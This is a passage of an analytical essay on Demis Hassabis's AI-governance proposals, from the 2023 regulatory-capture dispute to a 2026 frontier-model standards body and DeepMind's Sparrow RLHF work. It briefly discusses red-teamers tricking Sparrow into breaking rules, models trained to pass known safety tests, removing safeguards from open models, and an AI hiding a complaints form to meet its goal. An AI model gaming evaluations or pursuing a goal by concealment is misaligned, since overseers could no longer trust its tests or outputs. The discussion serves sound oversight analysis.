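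This argument is also awkward for Hassabis. If LeCun's careful work would not stop a reckless developer, neither would Google DeepMind's. Even if his company solved every technical problem of controlling AI, the danger could remain unless something required other developers to use its solutions.

### The lobbying charge and his reply

LeCun also told the Financial Times that the companies calling for regulation wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Regulatory capture means an industry bends the rules, or the body that enforces them, to its own advantage. He accused leading companies of a "superiority complex" for arguing that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely.

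The physicist Max Tegmark had written on X that "snark and corporate lobbying" could not refute the arguments of Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and others. On Sunday 29 October, three days before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, LeCun replied that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying". If their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI. *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, a syndicated CNBC report on NBC Chicago, recounts the exchange.

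Regulatory capture could happen without anyone lying. Suppose a government requires a safety audit that costs $5 million. That would add 5% to the costs of a company that spends $100 million on training a model, but a start-up with $3 million in the bank couldn't afford it and would have to abandon its project. A ban on publishing powerful models would help large companies even more, because it would remove competitors who give away what those companies sell. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", DailyAI reported.

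Google had a possible motive of this kind. In a memo leaked in 2023, a Google engineer warned that people working on open models were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million. Hassabis told Patel that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. LeCun's fear that regulation would eliminate open models also had some basis. Hassabis accepted open release for the time being but expected governments to consider limits on access later.

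Hassabis replied to LeCun through CNBC on Tuesday 31 October. He said he "pretty much" disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and denied that DeepMind was trying to achieve regulatory capture. He then set out three kinds of risk that he thought people needed to worry about:

- **Near-term harms**, such as misinformation, deepfakes and biased systems.
- **Misuse**, in which bad actors turn general-purpose technology to harmful ends. He treated this as a question of how widely the systems spread and who has access to them.
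- **Technical AGI risk**, in the longer term. Developers have to keep the systems controllable, decide what values and goals to give them, and make sure the systems stick to those goals.

In this list, Hassabis explained clearly what worried him, but he did not answer LeCun's question about who would benefit from the rules. His safety argument matches Google's commercial interest most closely on misuse, because the obvious remedy is to restrict access to powerful models, and some of Google's rivals were giving theirs away. He could have named a rule he supported that would hurt Google more than its smaller competitors, but he did not do so in his reported reply to CNBC.

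Hinton gave a better answer to Ng. He wrote the same day that if the fear of extinction was a conspiracy by big technology companies, it was odd that he had left Google to speak freely about it. Many of the other signatories were professors with no AI company to protect. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was known for releasing its models openly, had signed too. This makes it hard to believe that large companies invented the fear. But Hinton's resignation is not evidence against LeCun's separate claim that Hinton and Bengio were sincere and were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to ban open research.

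LeCun also had an interest, since Meta was the largest company promoting open models. If motive discredits Hassabis's warning, it equally discredits LeCun's reassurance. A company can profit from a true warning, so none of these accusations is relevant to whether AI could cause human extinction. They do matter for deciding which companies should help write the rules.

Some critics suspected that the statement was marketing more than lobbying. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", as someone might to look dangerous without having to fight. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, so the warning also advertises the product. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all refused to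 sign the earlier letter calling on them to stop some of their work, but they signed this statement, which made no specific request. Rushkoff nevertheless told Popular Science that most of the signatories meant well.

In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a freelance journalist argues from private conversations and older statements that the founders' fears are genuine. The essay also points out that the technology industry broadly opposed Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Companies that wanted strict rules as a barrier to competitors should have welcomed the bill, so the industry's opposition is some evidence against the theory of capture, at least in its simple form. The opposition fits the suspicion of marketing fairly well, because a company that warns of danger only as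 marketing would be expected to resist any law that followed. It reveals little about what Hassabis wanted in May 2023, since it concerns the industry as a whole a year later.

### The harms already happening

Baker also argued that, whatever anyone's motives, talk of hypothetical extinction distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today", including biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and AI's energy use. Before the Bletchley summit, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, similarly argued that governments should concentrate on tangible risks, above all misinformation, and that existential risk was not a productive subject for public policy.

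DAIR also raised the issue of responsibility, writing in a response to the pause letter that harms follow from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It circulated that response again on the day of the extinction statement. If a landlord's screening program rejects tenants because of their race, for example, a court can make whoever built or bought the program pay. A warning about future machines doesn't accuse anyone, so it is a comfortable topic for a company that might have to answer for its present ones.

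Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them, and his press release called it crucial to address both present and future risks. He is right in principle, since a government can investigate biased hiring software and pay for research on AGI in the same year. But Baker was talking about what happens in practice, where ministers and journalists have limited time. The statement did not stop EU lawmakers from approving draft AI rules two weeks later, though this is weak evidence against Baker's claim because the EU had begun work on the law two years earlier. Whether the statement shifted attention within later debates is an empirical question that their exchange did not settle.

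Hassabis counted near-term harms among the risks of AI and told CNBC that "we need to deal with" them. He also wanted to make extinction risk a credible subject, which helps explain why he signed a sentence about extinction alone. Politicians already took bias and misinformation seriously, but many still regarded extinction as science fiction.

Hassabis discussed AI's present harms in his interview with Patel. Patel asked about the low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya and India who label data to train AI systems. Hassabis said his company was careful to pay living wages and choose responsible partners, and that AI systems might later do much of the rating themselves. To counter deepfakes, he wanted AI-generated media to carry watermarks, hidden marks that are hard to remove, and he called the need for them pressing.

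Patel also asked about the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, a critique of large language models. Its co-author Timnit Gebru left Google in the dispute over the paper and later founded DAIR. Hassabis didn't say whether he had read the paper. He talked about models that state falsehoods and said DeepMind had many ideas for making them more accurate. In each case he described a problem that responsible developers could solve, whereas DAIR wanted outsiders to have the power to hold companies accountable.

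## The climate comparison and his proposals for international bodies

Hassabis made his most concrete proposals of 2023 for who should oversee AI developers in an October interview with The Guardian, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. Milmo (2023) reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* that he thought the world had to act immediately. He suggested that governments start with a scientific panel, add a joint research laboratory and eventually create an inspectorate.

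### A warning about delay

Hassabis compared AI to climate change mainly to warn against delay, rather than to claim that the two are equally dangerous. He told The Guardian that the world had taken "too long to coordinate an effective global response" to climate change and was living with the consequences. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said.

The history of climate policy supports his complaint. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a framework convention two years later. It took until the Paris Agreement of 2015 for nearly all of them to promise to limit their emissions, and each government chose its own target. By 2023 the world was emitting over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990.

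Agreement on AI is likely to be slow for a similar reason. A country that burns coal keeps the electricity but shares the warming with everyone else. Similarly, a country keeps the revenue when it lets its companies release poorly tested models, but a pathogen designed with one of those models could kill people anywhere. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others to act. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues had made much the same argument in July in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They added that national rules might not protect even the countries that adopt them, because AI products and their effects cross borders. Three of the paper's eleven authors, including Lewis Ho, worked at Google DeepMind. Hassabis was not an author, but the paper is a good guide to what governance researchers at his company thought of the bodies he later proposed.

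The comparison is weaker on how much was known. By 1988 scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air for thirty years, and they had known since the nineteenth century that it traps heat. They still argued about how fast the planet would warm, but temperature measurements could settle the matter. Nobody could measure the danger from AI in a similar way in 2023, and Ho and colleagues found "significant disagreement even among experts" about what advanced systems would bring. The remedy for AI was also less clear. Burning less fossil fuel limits warming, though it is hard to get governments to do it. Hinton thought AI was the bigger threat, but said "it's not at all clear what you should do" about it, as quoted in Daniel (2023), *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*.

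This ignorance makes governments harder to persuade, because a finance minister can't easily justify spending to prevent a harm nobody has measured. It is also a reason to start early. Even late action on global warming limits the damage because warming builds up over decades, but AI might go from harmless to dangerous in only a few generations of models. Hassabis told The Guardian that current systems posed no risk but that the next few generations might, once they could plan and remember.

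In one respect, AI should have been an easier problem than climate change, because only a handful of companies could train a frontier model in 2023, while almost everyone on Earth causes some carbon emissions.

However, Hassabis's plan fits awkwardly with his own argument. He wanted to begin with a scientific panel, which was the part of the climate response that had worked quickly. The IPCC finished its first report in two years. Most of the delay came afterwards, when governments had the science and argued about who should bear the costs. The Paris Agreement came 27 years after the panel was created. On the same schedule, an AI effort begun in 2023 would produce a comparable agreement in 2050, long after the date by which Hassabis thought AGI might exist. The full lesson from climate change would have been for governments to start negotiating rules while the scientists were still writing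 their report.

### An IPCC for AI

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Scientists from many countries read the studies and judge how much confidence each finding deserves. Government delegates then review the summary line by line with the scientists. They can ask for different wording, but it must stay consistent with the underlying report. This is slow, but a government that has approved every sentence can't easily dismiss the result later. The panel makes no rules, and it tries to be relevant to policy without telling governments which policies to adopt.

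Hassabis wanted to start with something similar for AI, "a scientific and research agreement with reports", and build up from there. If governments wanted to know whether chatbots give a would-be terrorist more help with a biological weapon than a search engine does, for example, a panel could collect the studies, identify the badly designed ones, and give every government the same answer. Ho and colleagues, who called their version a Commission on Frontier AI, thought it could also assess how regulation affects innovation and who gains from the technology.

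The idea was already popular. A week before the interview, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, called for an IPCC-style panel on AI. According to The Guardian, British officials also supported the idea, but apparently thought the United Nations should oversee the panel's creation. Ho and colleagues cite a 2018 article proposing an intergovernmental panel on AI. Hassabis was lending his reputation to an existing proposal, which may have been more useful than making a new one.

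A panel like the IPCC relies on existing research. Ho and colleagues point out that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. There was no comparable literature on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and much of the best evidence was inside companies. Ho and colleagues suggest that a commission could organise conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more work.

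They also worried that if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, each might choose people who suited its interests. Climate science is established enough to resist some political pressure, but the study of AI risk was not. A panel with members from every region would have more legitimacy, but its members would find it harder to agree on anything that mattered. The panel would also have to work quickly, because models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Ho and colleagues concluded that the aim was worthwhile, but that smaller and less formal groups of advisers might do better.

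Governments have since tried two versions of the idea. After the Bletchley summit, they backed the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and whose advisory panel includes representatives of about thirty countries. An interim edition came out in 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises the evidence and doesn't recommend policies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI, whose forty members must produce a similar yearly report, also without policy recommendations.

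This part of Hassabis's plan, which required the least of governments, has therefore come about more or less as he described it. As with climate change, agreeing on what to do has been harder than producing reports. Soon after the first full edition of the safety report appeared, many governments met for a summit in Paris. Axios reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement on AI safety, although critics had already complained that it contained no enforceable commitments.

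### A CERN for AI safety

CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 because none could afford the necessary accelerators alone. Member states share the cost, and physicists from all over the world use the same machines and publish their findings.

Hassabis told The Guardian he would "like to see eventually" an equivalent of CERN for AI safety that would do research internationally. He gave no budget, location or list of members. Ho and colleagues described a similar body, the AI Safety Project, in more detail. It would recruit some of the world's best researchers to work on making advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse, and would give them a great deal of computing power, skilled engineers and access to the leading developers' models. It would not have to be purely intergovernmental like CERN, since much of the expertise was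 in companies and charities.

The economic case for such a laboratory is good. If one company pays for research into a better safety method and publishes it, every competitor benefits without sharing the cost, so companies will probably do less of this research than the world needs. A joint laboratory could also have studied the scaling question with models from several developers, for example by checking whether a method of scalable oversight that worked on one company's model also worked on another's.

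Ho and colleagues doubted that a new laboratory would be the best way to do safety research. Safety researchers may do their best work beside the people who build the systems. If the laboratory hired them away, the companies would have fewer employees who could spot a problem before a release. Joint appointments might help, with researchers dividing their time between the laboratory and a company.

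Access to models is a harder problem. Anyone who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) has the model. A company that has spent $100 million on a training run will be reluctant to show the weights to an international staff that includes its rivals' colleagues, and a leak could also put a dangerous system in the wrong hands. CERN does not have this problem because nobody sells access to a competing collider. Ho and colleagues replied that some research, such as designing evaluations, requires only sending a model questions. Research into a model's inner workings needs the weights, but might not need the newest and most sensitive ones.

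That is a reasonable compromise for many purposes, but it is less satisfactory for the scaling question because findings about older models may not apply to newer ones.

Hassabis did not discuss these problems in the interview, although three of his employees had helped describe them in July. No such international laboratory appears to exist as of October 2026, but national institutes do some of the work it would have done. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of the government taskforce that was writing guidelines for testing models when Hassabis spoke to The Guardian. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Such institutes exchange testing methods through an international network, but each answers to its own government.

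### Inspectors for AI

Hassabis said the last stage might "one day" be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), "which actually audits these things". The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare what material they have and let inspectors verify it. The inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They pay particular attention to quantities from which a country might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. If a state's accounts do not add up, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

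Ho and colleagues described several degrees of supervision for AI. Under the mildest, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. A stricter body could check whether each country had adopted and enforced good rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. The strictest, and the most like the IAEA, would look for large data centres and inspect them. They expected that more intrusive supervision would be harder for countries to agree on.

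An AI inspector would lack a nuclear inspector's main advantage, which is that plutonium is scarce, physical and hard to make. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place, which an inspector could count, but the finished model is a file that somebody can copy onto a few hard drives.

The falling cost of training, which Hassabis gave Mallaby as a reason against a long moratorium, would also make inspection harder. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $100,000 after six years. If governments took that long to negotiate an inspectorate, thousands of organisations could by then afford to train the model that had worried governments at the start. Inspectors could still watch the largest runs, where new dangers would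 probably appear first, but they could do little about older dangers as they spread.

Inspectors would also need to know what to look for. There is rough agreement on how much plutonium is dangerous, but in 2023 nobody could name the test score at which a language model became dangerous. This is the best argument for Hassabis's sequence, since a scientific panel and a laboratory would help work out what an inspectorate should measure. But it doesn't explain why governments should have waited for the results before discussing who could enter the data centres.

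Countries would also need a reason to let inspectors in. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states help with civil nuclear power in return. Ho and colleagues suggested that countries could make access to advanced chips or models depend on taking part, or refuse to import AI from countries without certification, much as states close their airspace to flights from places that lack ICAO's approval. Their paper also included a fourth institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop advanced AI for countries that could not build their own, and membership could be a reward for accepting the rules. Hassabis's three stages contained no equivalent, so his list was less clear about how countries would benefit than about what they would have to accept.

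Even a good offer might not be enough for the major powers, which would fear that rivals were secretly cheating or that foreign inspectors would steal what they saw. Ho and colleagues thought it would be "highly difficult" to set up adequate monitoring across the main geopolitical divides, and cited failed attempts to agree on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. They still hoped that automated monitoring might one day let inspectors check a training run without learning its secrets.

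Hassabis told The Guardian that none of his regulatory analogies was "directly applicable" to AI, though existing institutions offered "valuable lessons". This caveat applies most strongly to the IAEA.

### The safety Kitemark

In the same interview, Hassabis suggested a simpler form of oversight, in which AI models might one day earn a safety Kitemark by passing "this battery of 1,000 tests, or 10,000 tests". The Kitemark is a British quality mark that manufacturers can put on products such as crash helmets once independent testers have approved them.

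The number of tests matters a good deal. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of situations, and a tester picks *n* situations at random. The chance that the model passes every test is:

P(pass all tests) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that fails once in 1,000 situations has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests but almost no chance of passing 10,000, which is a good reason to run the larger number. But a model that fails once in 10,000 situations still has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000, and if it answered 10 million requests a day, it would fail about 1,000 times daily. That record would be excellent if the failures were bad jokes, but alarming if they were instructions for making a pathogen.

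The formula also makes the tests look more reliable than they are, because it assumes that they resemble what people will ask. Someone who wants to misuse a model keeps trying requests until one works, rather than choosing them at random. Developers who know the tests can train the model to pass them without making it much safer in general. Unlike a crash helmet, an open model can also change after it gets its mark, because users who download it can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A Kitemark could still be worth having, as long as the testers kept some tests secret, replaced them often and examined each new version of a model.

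It would be easier to set up than an inspectorate because it would need no treaty. One country could start it, and its companies could volunteer. By 2026, Hassabis's own proposals had moved roughly in this direction.

### From safety research to building AGI

In 2023 Hassabis had presented climate change as a mistake from which the world could learn, but at the Paris summit in February 2025 he cited it to Axios as evidence that the world was not learning. "Just look at climate," he said. "There seems to be less cooperation. That doesn't bode well." He had no specific plan for doing better, but thought governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part.

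Two months later he told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action on climate to come quickly enough to make a meaningful difference. He thought only technology, including new energy sources that AI would help develop, could solve the problem, and he compared AI to "the cavalry". This reasoning leaves a difficulty for AI itself, because better batteries might reduce the need for countries to cooperate on climate change, but Hassabis still thought AI needed international standards. He said that cooperation among countries, companies and researchers was what kept him up at night.

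His idea of a CERN also became more ambitious. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other major AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he replied, in remarks that the blog New Savanna (2026) quotes from a newsletter by Robert Wright. He said it had always been his dream that, as AGI came close, the best minds in the world would collaborate in an international equivalent of CERN and "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". According to an unofficial summary of a Bloomberg interview on the site Stellar Moments, he would include philosophers, social scientists and economists.

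By early 2026, at the latest, Hassabis's "CERN" meant building AGI as well as studying its safety. He may well have had this dream for years, as he said, but his 2023 proposal to The Guardian was narrower. He asked for "a Cern for AI safety", which could have operated while Google, OpenAI and the others kept developing their own systems.

A joint project to build AGI would avoid the two problems that Ho and colleagues feared with a safety laboratory. It would own the models, so it would not need to ask companies for access, and its safety researchers would work beside the developers. But companies would have to give up the most valuable part of their work, and governments would have to trust an institution that might soon control the world's most powerful technology.

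Early attempts to control nuclear weapons are a closer parallel than CERN. In 1946 the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would have taken control of dangerous nuclear activities worldwide. The plan failed because the Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. A joint project for the last steps to AGI would raise a similar dispute over who stops first. The leading company would lose its advantage the day it joined, and the others would fear that it had withheld something.

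According to the Stellar Moments summary, Hassabis called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment" and thought the leaders of the main laboratories might have to cooperate among themselves. In April 2026, Fortune quoted him as wanting more international coordination on safety, "although that's very hard with geopolitics as it is today".

### The American standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In it he called on the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. The plan did not depend on a treaty, and he did not mention the IPCC, CERN or the IAEA.

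The body would decide which benchmark scores made a system a frontier model. Developers would at first volunteer such models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

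This is much like the Kitemark of 2023, but it addresses some of its problems better. Hassabis wanted the testers to update their evaluations perhaps every three months, and eventually to write their own tests, which developers would not have seen. He also changed the order of his earlier plan, which would have started with an international scientific agreement and perhaps added audits later. Now testing would come first, in one country, and he hoped shared international standards would follow.

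Hassabis hoped to have the new body working before the end of the year, and recent events help to explain his hurry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), he had been preparing the plan for months but decided to publish it after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm. He called that model a "warning shot". According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an American export-control order had also frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis wanted something more systematic.

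The FINRA comparison is also inexact, because American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can expel them from the business, whereas AI developers would at first take part voluntarily. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would carry prestige, because it would show that a company was at the frontier. That might attract an ambitious start-up, but it would do little to keep a company in the scheme if its new model was about to fail.

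A compulsory version would have more power, though mostly over companies that want American customers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questioned why China would follow an American body, and noted that the Chinese government had called the previous month for a global AI organisation open to every country. Exclusion from the American market, which resembles the airspace rule that Ho and colleagues had described, might persuade a Chinese company that sells to Americans to comply. It would have little effect on a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download. Hassabis wanted the rules to cover open models from any country, but he also told Axios that within 18 months such models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control.

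Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* described the proposed slowdown as a potential "mandated pause". Hassabis was more tentative, saying the body could coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary". He did not say who would make that judgement or what test result would justify it. His 2023 advice on testing had also left this out.

His proposal got further than most. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. He gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind in August, partly to have time to "help influence what is to come", according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). The following month, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that had grown out of his idea, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic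 and Google working to create AI standards body* reported.

The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and launch it in late 2026 or early 2027, according to reporting by The Information summarised in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. It would set qualifications for independent auditors and rules for reporting safety incidents. Its planners disagree about whether it should also test models itself. Some think it should, because they believe CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

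SAFA would also start without government oversight, an essential part of Hassabis's design. The companies had wanted a partnership with the federal government, but it stalled after the White House told them to find a consensus in the industry first. FINRA answers to a public regulator, so brokers do not have the final say over their own rules. Without such oversight, the leading AI companies would be writing standards for themselves and their competitors.

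CNA reported that Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere is one of the smaller competitors, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails, but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. LeCun had made a similar accusation in 2023, and the accusation is harder to dismiss when the companies are setting up the body themselves. US Senator Bernie Sanders objected that voluntary industry standards were no substitute for "binding international safety rules". His demand is closer than SAFA is to the inspectorate that Hassabis had described to The Guardian.

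## What he said about controlling more capable systems

A standards body can require developers to keep their models under control, but someone still has to know how. In 2023 the main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Given Hassabis's warnings, an obvious question is whether he thought RLHF would keep working on far more capable systems. One way to find out is to suppose that it later fails badly on a system with the full range of human abilities, and ask which of his remarks, if any, would then be false. Only those remarks were predictions that RLHF would scale.

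In 2023, Hassabis spoke about how capable models would become, how often they would state falsehoods, and how people should test them and could stay in control. Hardly any of these remarks would be false in the imagined case, and several make more sense if RLHF might fail.

### How capable, and how soon

When Hassabis told Nilay Patel of The Verge in July that existing techniques might "hit a brick wall", he was talking about capability, not alignment. If progress in capability stalled, researchers would have more time to work on control.

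Hassabis's estimates of when AGI would arrive indicate how long he thought researchers had to find something better than RLHF if they needed it, though the estimates don't cover RLHF itself. In 2023 he thought AGI might be a decade away or less. He told TIME that a model too dangerous to release was probably "several generations down the line", and that researchers had a couple of years or more to prepare tests for such systems, which he said was "not actually a lot of time".

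Versions of The Guardian's October interview differ on whether he said that AGI or "god-like" AI was a long way off. AGI in his sense would match people, whereas "god-like" suggests something far beyond them. The "god-like" version fits better with what he told Nilay Patel in July, in an interview that has a full transcript.

His estimate of when AGI will arrive has changed little since. In February 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Demis Hassabis*, that he and his co-founders had thought of DeepMind in 2010 as a 20-year project and that it was on track. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away and guessed that it would take one or two more big breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). Taken literally, the 2024 remark points to about 2030 and the 2025 remark to 2030–35, while the July 2023 remark allowed for any date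 up to 2033.

### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

Hassabis's most concrete remarks about controlling a language model concerned Sparrow, DeepMind's unreleased chatbot. He co-authored the paper describing it, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022).

The researchers started with Chinchilla and gave it a sample conversation that showed how a good assistant behaves. They also wrote 23 rules. For example, Sparrow must not make threats, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings.

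Paid raters read unfinished conversations and picked the best of several possible replies. They also tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, then recorded whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on each set of judgements. The first scored replies by how much raters would like them, and the second estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Sparrow to do well on both scores.

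Sparrow could also search Google and show the rater a short passage to support its answer. A rater who doesn't know how far away the Moon is can still check whether the passage gives the same figure as the chatbot. This was a modest form of scalable oversight, since it let people judge answers to questions they could not have answered themselves.

The best version of Sparrow wrote eight possible replies, half of them with search results, and gave the user the one with the highest score:

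score = P(a rater prefers this reply to an average one) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the estimated probabilities that the reply obeys each of the *n* rules, and the second part of the formula is their geometric mean. Suppose there are 23 rules. A reply of average appeal that obeys them all scores 0.50. A second reply would please 73% of raters more than an average one, but it has a 1% chance of obeying one rule and is certain to obey the other 22. It scores 0.73 × 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.60, so Sparrow would choose it. A sufficiently popular reply can therefore win even though it almost certainly breaks a rule.

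### What the numbers measured

Raters who tried to make Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot, break a rule succeeded in 8% of their conversations. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. They also preferred its replies to those of versions guided only by the sample conversation.

At an 8% failure rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, if every attempt had the same chance of success. Hassabis said Sparrow's rate fell from 10% to 1%, and the 1% is lower than any figure Glaese and colleagues reported for the finished system under attack. He told TIME that the improvement had come "over time", so he may have meant later work or an easier test.

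A "supported" answer could also be false, because raters checked whether the passage backed the answer, and a website can be wrong. In a small separate check, some of the researchers looked up the facts themselves and rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. The questioners had not been trying to elicit mistakes, and Glaese and colleagues admitted that anyone who tried would find them easily.

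Some of the problems came from the human raters. The researchers had two people rate each conversation in a set. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters scored 0.53 on specific rules and only 0.37 on a general rule against harmful statements. Training also did little to stop Sparrow from giving medical or legal advice, using stereotypes or insulting people. Glaese and colleagues suspected this was partly because many of the raters who picked the best replies had never checked replies for rule-breaking, so they might have rewarded it unknowingly.

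Raters judged one conversation at a time, so they could not see some other problems. Sparrow might never say that women make bad scientists, yet rarely mention a woman when people ask about notable scientists, and no single answer would break its rule against stereotypes. On a set of ambiguous questions about different social groups, the average bias towards stereotypes rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means the model always gives the stereotyped answer. It rose in 10 of the 11 categories of question. Much of the increase seems to have occurred because the trained model was less likely to say that it didn't know.

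These numbers are small, and nobody was in danger from Sparrow. But they show that human feedback can improve what raters look at while something they don't look at gets worse, even with a chatbot whose every sentence an ordinary person could read.

Glaese and colleagues' method relied on human judges, and they wrote that "human supervision works only if the humans are well-informed and motivated", and that the way researchers collect judgements must allow for human error. They called their methods a useful starting point and suggested that future systems might help people judge their answers by arguing for and against them. Hassabis was a co-author, so before any of his 2023 warnings he had put his name to a condition for human supervision that might not hold for a far more capable system.

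### Obedience, usefulness and truth

Hassabis did not claim that Sparrow had solved the problem. He told Nilay Patel that DeepMind could perhaps make a model ten times better at sticking to facts and rules, but that this would sometimes reduce its "lucidness or creativity", making it less useful. He called this a Pareto frontier, the set of best available compromises between two goals, where a developer can improve one only by giving up some of the other.

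A chatbot that answers every question with "I can't answer that" never breaks a rule, but nobody would use it. When Glaese and colleagues trained a model only to please raters, people liked it much more, but it broke more rules.

Hassabis wanted the next generation of models to have "the best of both worlds". If developers can't achieve this, a company competing for users has a commercial reason to loosen the rules a little. Users notice at once when a chatbot refuses to help them, but may never notice that it has become easier to misuse.

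Hassabis was more hopeful about reducing false statements. Chatbots sometimes invent academic references, for instance by combining the titles of two real papers and adding the most famous names in the field. Hassabis had seen this himself when he asked models to summarise areas of research. He told TIME that reinforcement learning might make models ten times more truthful, but a full solution would need "other innovations". A model could look facts up, check its answer with a search engine before giving it, or treat a reference as a single unit instead of predicting it word by word.

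He went further with Nilay Patel, saying he saw no theoretical reason why these systems could not reach "extremely high levels of accuracy and reliability" within a few years. This is the closest he came in the two interviews to predicting that people would be able to control language models. It is unclear whether his claim would be false if RLHF failed on far more capable models.

Hassabis's prediction about reliability probably did not mean that he expected RLHF to control more capable systems. He was answering a question about whether models would mislead people, and by reliability he seems to have meant that they would get their facts right. A model can do that and still pursue the wrong goal. For example, an AI system asked to reduce customer complaints might hide the complaints form without telling customers anything false. Hassabis also expected tools such as search to help, so his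 prediction could come true even if RLHF had reached its limits.

Invented references are also among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can look for the paper and find that it doesn't exist. Reducing them would be poor evidence about performance on tasks that have no such check. And if Hassabis thought reinforcement learning alone would not completely stop chatbots from making things up, it would be odd to claim he believed it would be enough to control AGI.

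### Letting models rate one another

Nilay Patel asked whether the people who label data and rate answers would always have to do so. Hassabis replied that human raters were "the best we can do" for safety testing at the time. This would be true whether or not reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works for more capable systems, since the best available method can still be inadequate.

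He thought models might eventually take over much of the work by rating one another. In outline, such a scheme would run like this:

1. A model answers a large number of requests.
2. Another version of the model rates or criticises the answers.
3. People check some of those ratings against their own judgement.
4. Where the two disagree, developers correct the model that does the rating. Once the two agree closely enough, its ratings can replace most of the human ones.

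Hassabis compared this to a game. He said AI ratings might not be as good as human ones but could handle the "bread and butter" work, with people calibrating the result at the end.

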